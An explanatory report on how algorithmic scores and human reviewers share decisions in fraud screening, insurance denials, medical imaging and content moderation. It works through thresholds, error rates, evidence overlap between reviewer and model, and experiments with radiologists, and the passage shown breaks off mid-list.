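# Algorithmic pre-assessment with a human final decision in fraud review, clinical triage and content moderation

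## How an algorithm's pre-assessment and a human's final decision fit together

Banks, hospitals, social networks and many other organisations have far more payments, scans, posts and other items to check than their staff could get through one by one. A common solution is for an algorithm to judge every item first and produce a pre-assessment, which may be a score, a flag, a ranking or a recommendation. A human reviewer, such as a fraud investigator, clinician or content moderator, then makes the final decision. The arrangement works the same way whether the algorithm is a machine-learning model or a short list of fixed rules.

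Two questions matter most here. The first is what happens when an organisation discloses the settings behind the pre-assessment, either to the reviewer or to the person whose claim or post is being judged. The second is what the reviewer still adds if they and the algorithm assess the same evidence with about the same skill. Answering either question requires knowing which items reach the reviewer and what information comes with them.

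The usual phrase for these arrangements, "human in the loop", doesn't help much. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that it hides the design choices that matter: whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the human's own judgement, whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or waits for an instruction to act, and how much the information available to the human and the machine overlaps.

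### The steps, from data to feedback

The payments company Stripe, for example, publishes the default settings of Radar, its fraud filter for card payments. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a model scores each payment from 0 to 99, using hundreds of risk factors about the payment and patterns from across the businesses that use Stripe. By default, Radar blocks payments that score 75 or higher without a person looking at them first. It lets the rest through, and queues only those scoring 65 to 74 for manual review, if the merchant's plan includes that feature.

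Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, gives a general form of this routing. The system approves an item when its score S is at or below a lower threshold L, blocks it when S is at or above an upper threshold H, and sends everything in between to an analyst. The organisation can set separate limits on the two errors automation can make, approving a fraud and blocking an honest payment. This is selective automation, in which people decide only the cases where the algorithm's confidence is low. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) proposes the same two-threshold rule for fraud, medical images and content moderation.

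Setting the thresholds is a business decision that can depend on staffing. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, sets the alert threshold so that the alerts would keep five analysts busy. Whether a payment counts as suspicious therefore depends partly on how many analysts are available to review it.

The reviewer then opens the case, with or without seeing the score, and either follows the recommendation or overrides it. Reviewers may have a formal right to override that they can't use in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes an example from Poland in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories, and advisers at the employment service had the authority to change the result. But they had heavy workloads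 and no clear guidelines on when to change it, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Someone who receives an unfavorable decision may then appeal. Appeals mostly correct mistakes such as blocking an honest customer, because a fraudster whose payment was approved has no reason to complain. The correction can also be partial. A merchant who knows that Radar has blocked a good customer can add that customer to an allow list, but this doesn't retry the lost payment.

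Finally, decisions and outcomes are used to train the model. Meta trains its moderation technology on every decision its human reviewers make, and Stripe's models learn from payments that merchants report as fraudulent. But past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. When a payment is blocked, no one learns whether it would have turned out to be honest. This is called the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a model retrained only on the cases it accepted can end up arbitrarily far from the solution it would reach with outcomes for everyone. Stripe deliberately alters the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure its models and gather data for new ones, so a merchant's reviewer will occasionally see an altered score.

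### Which outcomes a person must decide

Two organisations can share all of these steps and still differ on which outcomes require human review. In breast screening with AI support, a radiologist typically reads every mammogram and uses the algorithm's score as additional information. The score may also determine whether one radiologist or two read the images, as it did in MASAI, a Swedish screening trial.

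In most fraud review, people see only flagged items, and content moderation is similar. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), its systems may remove posts rated near-certain to break the rules, while less certain cases join a ranked queue for human review. Meta, Facebook's parent, gave much the same account in November 2024, with the queue ordered by severity, virality and likelihood of violation. Some systems leave even fewer decisions to people. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a system that looks for compromised accounts and decides automatically, with human review only for a subset of managed accounts, where a false alarm would do the most damage to a real business.

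US health insurance has moved towards a different rule, which requires a human decision only when the outcome goes against the patient. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), four states passed laws against AI denials in 2025. Washington followed with *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), in force since June. Insurers there may use algorithms to process and approve treatment requests, but may not use them "without human review to deny care" on grounds of medical necessity.

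Stripe and Facebook fully automate their most confident adverse decisions, the blocks and the near-certain removals. Washington, by contrast, requires a person to make every denial on medical grounds, regardless of the software's confidence. An insurer and a payments company could therefore run identical models and still send different cases to their staff. The insurer's staff would get the cases that look worst, while the payments company's staff would get the doubtful ones just below them.

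Unless people review every case, they make the final decision only on the cases that reach them. In sanctions screening, for example, banks check names against lists of sanctioned people. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) reports a test of language models on the first level of alert review, where the choice is to dismiss an alert or escalate it. A model that escalates fewer alerts saves work, but it also leaves more dismissals without human review, and a wrong dismissal can let a sanctioned customer through. Checking the escalated alerts a second time would not catch these errors. The paper recommends drawing the human review sample from the dismissals.

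### A worked example

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% (1,000 claims) are fraudulent. The algorithm scores all of them, and reviewers see only the claims above the threshold. Here are two places the insurer could put it:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frauds flagged | 800 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 4,950 of 99,000 | 990 of 99,000 |
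| Total flags for review | 5,750 | 1,590 |
| Share of flags that are fraud | 14% | 38% |
| Frauds that nobody sees | 200 | 400 |

Sensitivity, the share of frauds that the algorithm flags, falls from 80% at the looser threshold to 60% at the stricter one. Specificity, the share of honest claims that it leaves alone, rises from 95% to 99%. Precision, the share of flags that are fraud, rises from 14% to 38%. Precision describes the cases a reviewer sees, and at the looser threshold about six in seven of those are honest.

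A system that catches more true cases will typically also raise more false alarms, as *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) notes. Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one brings 200 more frauds into review but adds 4,160 reviews, or about 21 per extra fraud. At six minutes a case, the median that *PixSim* assumes, that is roughly two hours of work for each extra fraud. Whether it's worth it depends on the size of the frauds. Reviewing skill doesn't change the bottom row of the table, so even a team of perfect investigators would still miss 200 frauds at the looser threshold.

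Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are fraudulent. If 20% of the claims were fraudulent, the same algorithm would have a precision of 80% at the looser threshold. Test results are therefore easy to misread. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) reports a model that catches 60% of suspicious accounts and flags 15% of harmless ones, for a precision of 50%. The paper compares this with industry estimates that over 95% of alerts from today's rule-based monitoring are false, and calls the improvement roughly an order of magnitude.

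However, 20% of the accounts in the synthetic test data were suspicious. At a base rate of 1%, the same detection and false-positive rates would produce 600 true alerts and 14,850 false ones per 100,000 accounts. Precision would then be just under 4%, no better than that of the rules the algorithm was meant to improve on. The paper warns that precision drops at lower base rates, but a drop this large would eliminate the advantage reported in its main comparison.

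Nobody reviews the 94,250 unflagged claims, so the insurer has to sample them to find out about the 200 frauds among them. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-triage system in production that works this way. People audit some of the items that the algorithm passed, and each audited item is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If the insurer audits one unflagged claim in a hundred, each fraud it finds counts as a hundred in its estimate of the total.

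The insurer would audit about 940 claims and expect to find two frauds, which gives the right estimate of 200 on average. But about one time in seven the audit would find no fraud, and the insurer could conclude that it was missing none. A bigger audit would make the estimate more reliable but take more of the same analysts' time. In one of Deng's tests, which simulated audits on a public fraud dataset, the system automated 84.4% of decisions. That left 15.6% for people, but the total review workload was 24.1%.

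### What an organisation can disclose, and to whom

The decision parameters are the settings that turn data into a pre-assessment, together with the error rates that follow from them. An organisation can reveal any of these:

- the inputs, meaning which data the algorithm uses
- the weights, meaning how much each input counts, or a plain-language summary of the logic
- the score or confidence level for the item at hand
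- the thresholds, and what happens on either side of them
- the sensitivity and specificity, and the precision at the real base rate

An institution can explain how an algorithm reached its result to the reviewer, who has to decide how far to trust a flag, or to the person being judged, who may want to contest the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends both. It asks EU institutions to show staff a confidence score with each output and a plain-language account of the logic or reasoning, and to give the people affected explanations that let them understand, review and challenge the decision. The checklist doesn't mention the precision of the flags (the share that are correct). This seems like an oversight, because a reviewer who knows that six flags in seven are false will approach each one very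 differently from a reviewer who assumes that most are right.

Some disclosures also go to regulators and intermediaries. Washington's law requires insurers to give doctors and hospitals the written clinical criteria on request, and to let the insurance commissioner audit their policies for using AI. Each denial notice must include the credentials of the clinician who oversaw the denial. Utah, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to the public, the regulator, the providers in their network and every enrollee. This disclosure reaches many people but gives them very little information, since they can learn that an algorithm took part without learning its inputs or its threshold.

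Stripe partly discloses how it scores payments. It publishes the cut-offs of 65 and 75 and shows merchants some of the reasons for a particular score, but it doesn't publish the weights. A fraudster who knows the cut-offs still has to guess what raises a payment's score above them.

### Why a person has the last word

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might want a human to play in an automated decision. The most obvious is correcting errors, and the most common argument for it is that the algorithm lacks context. Their example is an algorithm that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can see that. Supporters of California's SB 1120 made the same argument on a State Senate page, saying that an algorithm doesn't have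 complete information about a patient's history and needs. This argument assumes that the reviewer has information the algorithm lacks. A claims reviewer who has only the file the algorithm scored is less able to correct it than the doctor is.

Accountability is another reason to leave the final decision to a human. The Washington legislature wrote that it wanted licensed professionals to "remain responsible" for decisions about treatment. This makes sense if the professional has the time and power to decide. Crootof and colleagues also describe a cynical version of this reason, in which the human is there to take the blame in place of the organisation or the developer.

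The law can also require a human reviewer, regardless of what that person contributes. From July 2027, EU anti-money-laundering rules will require meaningful human intervention in automated due-diligence decisions. Law can also create an odd incentive to add a person, because, as Wilson and colleagues point out, some EU data protection rights apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing" and may not apply once a person is involved. Several of the nine roles, such as protecting dignity or slowing the process down, are unrelated to accuracy, so a reviewer could fill them without improving any decisions.

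When the aim is accuracy, separate roles are meant to provide two checks instead of one. The EDPS checklist includes the "4 eyes principle", under which more than one person independently oversees any high-stakes decision, and the same reasoning applies to an algorithm and a human reviewer. If their errors are independent, the probability that both are wrong is the product of their individual error rates.

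At the insurer's looser threshold, the algorithm wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. Suppose the reviewers wrongly refuse 3% of the honest claims they see, a figure that *PixSim* assumes for its analysts. Then only 0.15% of honest claimants are refused, about 149 people instead of 4,950. But the second check also lets more frauds through, because a fraud is stopped only if it fails both checks. If reviewers refuse 85% of the frauds that reach them (the simulator's most generous assumption), they stop 680 of the 800, and the number that escape rises from 200 to 320. Reviewers who see only flagged claims can clear honest claimants but can't catch frauds the algorithm missed, whereas a radiologist who reads every scan can correct both kinds of error.

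This multiplication depends on the errors being unrelated, and how nearly that is true varies by task. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at spotting synthetic images offered as legal evidence. Across 999 images, whether people got an image right correlated only weakly with whether any one model did (0.26 to 0.34), while the models correlated strongly with each other (0.66 to 0.84). A person was therefore a far more independent second check on that task than another model would have been. Human and AI errors seem less independent in mammography, where the lesions that radiologists find difficult tend to be difficult for AI as well, according to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026).

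A human check is less reliable when the reviewer relies on the same evidence as the algorithm. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) measures this overlap as the share of the algorithm's cues that the human already has. Reviewers show correlation neglect when they treat agreement with the algorithm as independent confirmation despite a high overlap. If a misleading invoice fooled the algorithm and the reviewer reads the same invoice, the reviewer is more likely to be fooled too, so multiplying by 3% is no longer correct.

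## Theory: what the reviewer adds when both judge from the same evidence

### One flag or two

How much a second judgement adds depends on how often the two judges make the same mistakes. This overlap matters a great deal when the condition is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an algorithm each catch 70% of the sick patients and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy ones.

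Suppose 1,000 out of a million patients are sick. The algorithm flags 700 of the sick and 9,990 of the healthy, so a flagged patient has only a 6.5% chance of being sick. If the doctor is as accurate as the algorithm and their errors are independent, both flag 490 sick patients and about 100 healthy ones, so a patient flagged by both has an 83.1% chance of being sick. A doctor who wouldn't start treatment at 6.5% might well start it at 83.1%.

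If the doctor and the algorithm read the same X-ray in the same way, the doctor flags exactly the patients that the algorithm flagged. The second flag then adds no information, so the chance of disease stays at 6.5%.

Even a little dependence causes most of this damage. Suppose the doctor and the algorithm use the same evidence in one case out of ten, and so give the same answer, but judge independently in the other nine. A patient flagged by both then has a 32% chance of disease. If they share evidence in half of the cases, the chance is 11%. Independent false alarms coincide for only one healthy patient in 10,000, so even a little shared evidence produces most of the double false alarms.

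A doctor with correlation neglect would estimate the probability at 83.1% in all of these situations. Amin and colleagues cite evidence that people make this mistake, including an experiment with radiologists.

### What the algorithm's signal is worth

Amin and colleagues value a signal by how much it could reduce a person's expected loss, meaning the average cost of their errors. The marginal value of the algorithm's signal is the reduction it allows on top of what the reviewer already knows, if the reviewer uses it perfectly. Real reviewers don't, so there is also a penalty for misuse, which measures how far their decisions fall from the ideal ones:

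Gain from assistance = marginal value of the signal − penalty for misuse

This equation holds for squared error and several other common ways of scoring predictions, whatever form the evidence takes. When the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the reviewer would have done better without the algorithm.

An algorithm's marginal value to a reviewer can be very different from its value alone. In the disease example, an algorithm whose flags raise the chance of disease to only 6.5% is almost worthless alone if nobody treats at 6.5%, but it's very valuable to a doctor with separate evidence. Conversely, an algorithm that summarises an X-ray could help a novice a great deal but give an expert no new information. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two values can be any number from zero upwards, so a hospital can't infer what an algorithm will add to its doctors' work from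 a benchmark score for the algorithm alone.

To measure shared evidence, the theory treats everything that anyone could find out about a case as a pool of small cues. The reviewer has some of these cues and the algorithm has some. If the algorithm uses 100 cues and the reviewer has 67 of them, the overlap, written λ, is 0.67.

The task in this model is to estimate a number, such as a patient's level of risk, and the loss is the squared error. Each cue is a noisy reading of the true number, with errors that follow a bell curve. Having more cues gives a more precise estimate, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. The model has three precisions:

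- τ_0 is the precision of the prior, which is what anyone would know before looking at the case
- τ_H is the precision of the reviewer's own evidence
- τ_A is the precision of the algorithm's signal, so it measures how strong the algorithm is

A reviewer with correlation neglect treats these as three independent sources, and averages them with weights in proportion to their precision. The total precision they think they have is T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A. Their expected loss is actually:

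Loss = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the loss if the sources really were independent. The second arises because an error in a shared cue pushes the reviewer's and the algorithm's readings in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel it. The covariance between the readings is λ/τ_H, and their weights in the average are τ_H/T and τ_A/T. The second term is twice the product of all three, or 2λτ_A/T².

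### Three regimes

If τ_0 and τ_H both equal 1, a reviewer working alone has a loss of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. With an overlap of 0.67 and a weak algorithm (τ_A = 0.5), T is 2.5 and the loss is 0.400 + 0.107 = 0.507, so the algorithm makes the reviewer slightly worse. With a stronger algorithm (τ_A = 1) and the same overlap, the loss is 0.333 + 0.149 = 0.482, which is better than working alone. The table adds a third, even stronger algorithm and an ideal reviewer who allows for the overlap correctly.

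| Algorithm's strength (τ_A) | Reviewer alone | Algorithm alone | Assisted reviewer with correlation neglect | Ideal assisted reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

Lower values are better. If you leave out the ideal reviewer, a different option does best in each row. Amin and colleagues call the three regimes impairment, where the person should work alone; complementarity, where the assisted reviewer does best; and automation, where the algorithm should decide alone.

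The table also splits the gain into the algorithm's marginal value and the penalty for misuse. For the weak algorithm, the marginal value is 0.017 (the ideal reviewer improves from 0.500 to 0.483), but the penalty is 0.024. At τ_A = 1, the marginal value more than doubles to 0.045, while the penalty grows only to 0.027.

The first cut-off is λ = 1/2. Adding a very weak algorithm, with τ_A close to zero, reduces the first term of the loss by τ_A/(τ_0 + τ_H)² and raises the second from zero to 2λτ_A/(τ_0 + τ_H)². These changes cancel when 2λ = 1. Even the weakest algorithm therefore helps if λ is below 1/2, but at higher values of λ the algorithm helps only if τ_A exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ_0 + τ_H), which is 0.68 in the example.

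Complementarity disappears at the other cut-off, λ = 0.75. At λ = 0.67, the assisted reviewer does best while τ_A is between 0.68 and 1.10, and above that the algorithm does better alone. More overlap narrows this range from both ends. At λ = 0.75, the algorithm only starts to help at τ_A = 1, where it matches the reviewer. With any more overlap, an algorithm strong enough to help the reviewer already does better alone.

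The cut-off of 1/2 doesn't depend on the other numbers, but the cut-off of 0.75 does. The general formula for the second cut-off is 1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ_0 + τ_H)), which gives 0.6 if the prior is four times as precise as the reviewer's evidence and close to 1 if the prior is very vague.

In this model, a reviewer with exactly the same evidence and skills as the algorithm has λ = 1 and τ_A = τ_H. If the reviewer is ideal, the second judgement adds nothing and the result stays at 0.5. A reviewer who treats agreement with the algorithm as confirmation ends up at 0.556, which is worse than either would do alone.

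### How well the assumptions hold

This is a very stylised model, and some of its assumptions fit fraud review or triage badly. One is that the output is an estimate, when most reviewers have to choose between yes and no. The same six researchers dealt with this in November 2026, in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, where the reviewer makes a binary choice and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the reviewer gives the algorithm full weight, the cut-off of 1/2 survives, but complementarity now disappears only at λ = 1. (The February formulas give the same thresholds if you set τ_0 to zero.)

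Double-counting evidence makes a reviewer too confident, but that doesn't always change the decision. If fraud and honesty are equally likely beforehand, a reviewer who counts the same evidence twice reaches the same decision with more confidence. When fraud is rare, the overconfidence matters much more because it can raise the reviewer's estimated probability of fraud from a justified 6.5% to an unjustified 83.1%, above the threshold for action.

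The assumption that cues are bell-shaped is harder to justify. Amin and colleagues extend their overlap result to cues of unequal weight, but only if no single cue dominates. Many fraud cases depend on one fact, such as whether a signature was forged. The model doesn't cover cases that a reviewer can settle with one phone call.

The November paper estimates the overlap in practice using data from ChatBench, an experiment with online workers. They answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an AI's response and gave a final answer. In the analysis of 2,199 answers from 315 workers, the overlap was 0.07 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.13 with Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller and weaker model.

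These numbers are surprisingly low, given that the worker and the AI had read the same question. By subject, the overlap was about 0.20 in maths, 0.04 in physics and roughly zero in moral reasoning. Overlap can be this low because a cue in this model includes the knowledge and reasoning a judge brings to the question, as well as the words on the page. So reading the same file doesn't by itself make a reviewer redundant, and the high-overlap results apply to people who also interpret the file as the algorithm does. A claims investigator working through a checklist of the same warning signs the algorithm scores is probably much closer to that case than a layperson answering physics questions, but we can't tell from ChatBench how close.

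The workers' main mistake was also different. They showed automation neglect, giving the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Assistance still raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%, but with GPT-4o they reached 85%, below the 88% the model scored alone. The data reject the hypothesis that workers ignored overlap completely, but there was too little overlap to measure how much of it they took into account.

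A reviewer who puts little trust in the algorithm can't double-count much of its evidence. At the level of trust in ChatBench, a weak algorithm would do harm to a reviewer with complete correlation neglect only if the overlap exceeded about 0.86, compared with 0.5 at full trust. But a reviewer with low trust also makes too little use of a strong algorithm's advice. The workers followed GPT-4o in 70% of the cases where it disagreed with their first answer. A simulated rule that weighed the worker's stated confidence against the AI's record on each question followed it in 92% of those cases and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

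The same kind of rule made the Llama results 1.4 points worse. The rule used only those two numbers, while the workers could read the answer and judge whether its reasoning made sense. With the weaker model, this judgment helped more than weighting the numbers correctly, so the workers were adding information that a formula for combining scores would have left out.

### Reviewers who learn

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" as algorithms improve, if people keep using them in the same flawed way. An ideal reviewer never does worse than the algorithm, because they can always adopt its answer. So the prediction depends on reviewers not learning from experience.

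*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses a reviewer who learns. In its model, an algorithm chooses which medical tests a doctor sees, and the doctor interprets the results using their own beliefs about how much each test matters. In one example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15, which greatly overrates the most informative test.

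For a single patient, the doctor's expected squared error is lowest when the algorithm hides the best test. The error is 0.0925 with the other two tests and 0.2525 with all three, which is worse than the 0.14 with no tests. If the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once, however, showing all three tests leads to an error of 0.2525 for the first patient and zero afterwards, while hiding the best test leads to an error of at least 0.09 for every patient. By the third patient, the total error is lower if the algorithm has shown all three tests from the start.

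The learner in that example is extremely fast and finds out the truth after every decision. Most screening work offers much less feedback, because of the selective labels problem and because a missed fraud may only come to light months later, if at all. A reviewer would also need to learn how often they and the algorithm are wrong on the same cases, which is harder than learning the weight of a test. Learning can weaken the case for automation, but it seems unlikely to happen just because people have used a system for a long time.

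### When the algorithm gets the reviewer's evidence

Amin and colleagues treat overlap as a property of the field of work that stays roughly constant as algorithms improve. They assume that the algorithm can reach only part of the pool of cues, and that a better model draws more cues at random from that part. If the reviewer knows 40% of the cues in that part, they will know about 40% of any large random draw from it. A better model therefore has a higher τ_A but the same λ.

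The algorithm and the reviewer can't share more cues than the reviewer has, so λτ_A can't exceed τ_H. With an overlap of λ = 0.67 and τ_H = 1, the algorithm's strength τ_A can't exceed 1.49. At that limit, the algorithm has every cue the reviewer has, so even an ideal reviewer adds nothing.

An algorithm that can't reach all of the reviewer's evidence may stop improving before the point where it would do better alone. Suppose that 30% of the reviewer's cues come from sources that no database records, such as talking to the patient. With the overlap still at 0.67, the algorithm runs out of new cues at τ_A = 1.04, just short of the 1.10 it would need. So predictions of inevitable automation, even in the model that produced them, also require that the algorithm can get most of what the reviewer knows.

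That condition is becoming easier to meet. Amin and colleagues accept that overlap can shift if models gain new kinds of input or sensors, or if people change how they work. What happens next depends on whose evidence the algorithm acquires. Start with a reviewer and an algorithm of equal strength (τ_0, τ_H and τ_A all equal 1) and an overlap of 0.5. Then increase the algorithm's strength to 1.5 in two different ways:

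| | λ | Algorithm alone | Assisted reviewer with correlation neglect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.444 |
| Algorithm gains the rest of the reviewer's evidence | 0.67 | 0.400 | 0.449 |
| Algorithm gains evidence that neither had | 0.33 | 0.400 | 0.367 |

The two upgraded algorithms perform equally well on their own. When the upgrade adds new evidence, the assisted reviewer does much better, and the two together still beat the algorithm alone. When it instead gives the algorithm the reviewer's own evidence, say through a recording of the consultation, the final decisions are slightly worse than before the upgrade, because the reviewer still counts what they heard in the room as separate confirmation. An ideal reviewer in this second case would copy the algorithm and score 0.400.

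A hospital or bank that gives its model access to staff notes and call recordings should therefore expect the model to improve and its reviewers to add less, unless it also gives the reviewers new evidence. Designers can also try to reduce the overlap between the model's judgments and the reviewers' directly, for example by training the model on what people tend to miss.

### Limits on combining two judgements

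Replacing the reviewer's intuition with a formula would not reliably avoid these problems. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that no fixed rule for turning the algorithm's and the reviewer's probabilities of fraud into a decision is safe, even when both judges are calibrated. A judge is calibrated if, for example, exactly 80% of the cases it rates at 80% turn out to be fraud.

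They call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate of the two judges in any possible situation, which is a very weak requirement. They call a rule non-collaborative if it always goes with the same judge, except where the other is completely certain. They prove that every reliable rule is non-collaborative. Averaging the two probabilities is therefore not reliable, and neither is going with whichever judge is more confident.

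It's easy to build a case that shows why. Take 100 claims which the reviewer and the algorithm each rate at either 80% or 40%:

- Both say 80% for 40 claims, and all of these are fraud.
- Both say 40% for another 40 claims, and half of these are fraud.
- They disagree on the last 20 claims, with each of them giving the higher rating to ten, and all of these are honest.

Both judges are perfectly calibrated. If each calls a claim fraud when its rating is above 50%, each makes 30 mistakes, ten on the claims they rated at 80% and 20 on the claims they rated at 40%. They disagree on 20 claims, all of them honest. Following the more confident judge means using the 80% rating, and averaging the two ratings gives 60%, so either rule calls all 20 claims fraud and makes 40 mistakes in total. A rule that required both judges to say 80% would make only 20. But no one could tell this from the ratings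 alone, and that rule could fail on another set of claims.

A record of both judgements alongside the outcomes would show what the reviewer adds. Peng and colleagues point out that the successful methods for combining predictions all rely on either independent errors or data about how the judges behave jointly. An organisation can't guarantee that a person's errors are independent of an algorithm's, so it needs the data. For a screening system, this means recording the reviewer's opinion before they see the score and finding out what happened to the cases, including some that the system would normally have blocked.

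A judge who can't be wrong about a case can always safely overrule the other. This suggests putting one judge in charge and having the other correct only obvious mistakes. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient refuses blood transfusions can safely overrule a recommendation to give one. Being 95% sure doesn't guarantee that overruling is safe, because the judges may disagree in exactly the cases where that 95% is misleading.

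The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to identify when combining judgments will work, based on the correlation between the two judges' errors. They derive a threshold for this correlation and claim that above it, no rule based on the judges' answers and confidence can beat the better judge.

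Their data support the general pattern. In 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI model on an image-labelling task, pairs below the threshold outperformed their better member by an average of 4.2 percentage points, while pairs above it gained a statistically insignificant 0.3. Gains were also larger when one partner's confidence was a much better guide than the other's to whether it was right. They rose from 2.1 points in the third of pairs with the smallest difference to 5.8 in the third with the largest.

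The threshold itself is less reliable. According to the paper, two judges who are each 80% accurate can gain only if their errors correlate below 0.8. But its formula is an approximation for judges who are barely better than chance, and at 80% accuracy it gives a threshold of 3.2, although a correlation can't exceed 1. The claim that gains are impossible above the threshold is also hard to reconcile with Amin and colleagues' model, in which an ideal reviewer can always gain something from an equally good algorithm unless the overlap is complete, because averaging two imperfectly correlated readings cancels some of the noise. It seems safer to interpret the result as meaning that gains become too small to be worthwhile when errors correlate strongly.

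Guo and colleagues also exclude discussion that produces a new answer, and Peng and colleagues consider only fixed rules for combining two probabilities. Neither result applies to a reviewer who gathers more evidence.

### How much of the decision is the reviewer's own

An organisation might still want to know whether its reviewers are deciding anything. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on entropy, which is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Let Y be the algorithm's recommendation and Z the final decision. The human share is:

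Human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is how uncertain the final decision is before you know anything about the case, and H(Z|Y) is how uncertain it remains once you know the algorithm's recommendation. The reviewers' share is 0 if they always follow the algorithm, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if their decisions have no connection to the recommendation.

If the algorithm flags half of all cases and reviewers override it 1% of the time, equally often in both directions, their share is 8%. The share rises to 47% when they override 10% of the time and to 100% when they override half the time, as they would on average if they decided by flipping a coin. The share therefore measures influence, which can be large even when reviewers make the decisions worse.

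Douer and Meyer calculate what the human share would be if reviewers used the algorithm perfectly. It depends mostly on how well the person and the algorithm can each distinguish the two kinds of case. They measure this ability as d′, the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. When the algorithm's d′ is more than double the person's, the human share should be under 20%. When the two values are equal, it should be 40% to 60% if both are high and 60% to 80% if both are low. These figures assume that the person and the algorithm have uncorrelated information. For a reviewer who reads the same file as the algorithm, the share would probably be lower, because the algorithm's recommendation would predict more of what the reviewer would have decided alone.

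They tested the predictions on 60 students in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019). The students played factory inspectors, and had to judge from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light gave them an algorithm's opinion. The students and the algorithm each had a d′ of either 1 (poor) or 2.3 (good):

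| Student | Algorithm | Ideal human share | Actual human share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

Most groups were fairly close to the ideal, but the poor judges with a good algorithm kept almost four times the influence they should have. Their final decisions had an effective d′ of 2.0, below the algorithm's 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. An auditor who saw only the 46% might have concluded that human oversight was working well.

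These are averages over many decisions, but an inquiry usually concerns one. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading after failing to act on a warning from its risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) ask whether people should always have to resign over an ignored warning when so many warnings are false. They propose two measures for a single case. The first scores how reasonable the person's action was by comparing its expected benefit with that of the best available action. The second takes the probabilities a rational person would reach from all the information and compares them with those they would reach from the system's information alone and from their own alone. The closer the probabilities based on all the information are to those based on the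 system's alone, the smaller the person's share of responsibility.

This second measure gives an odd result when the person and the system have the same evidence. Both sources then lead to the same probabilities, and Douer and Meyer set the person's share at one half. Their measure for repeated decisions would give the same person a share of zero, because the algorithm's recommendation would predict every decision the person made.

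## Experiments with experts who see an algorithm's estimate

In Amin and colleagues' model, a reviewer who counts shared evidence twice can do worse with an algorithm's help than alone. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, tests for this mistake in an experiment where 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an algorithm's predictions. The researchers first published the experiment in 2023 and revised the analysis in August 2026.

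### The radiology experiment

The radiologists assessed patients in four set-ups: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and the algorithm's predictions, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. The algorithm was CheXpert, a neural network from 2019 that gives a probability for each of 14 common findings. It uses only the X-ray, so it never had the clinical history that the radiologists saw in two of the set-ups.

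For each patient, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought each finding was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Before starting, the radiologists read about the algorithm's accuracy, looked at its output for 50 example patients and passed a comprehension test.

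Radiologists vary a lot in skill, so Agarwal and colleagues compared each person's readings in one set-up with the same person's readings in the others. They did this in three ways:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients once each, with 15 patients in each set-up.
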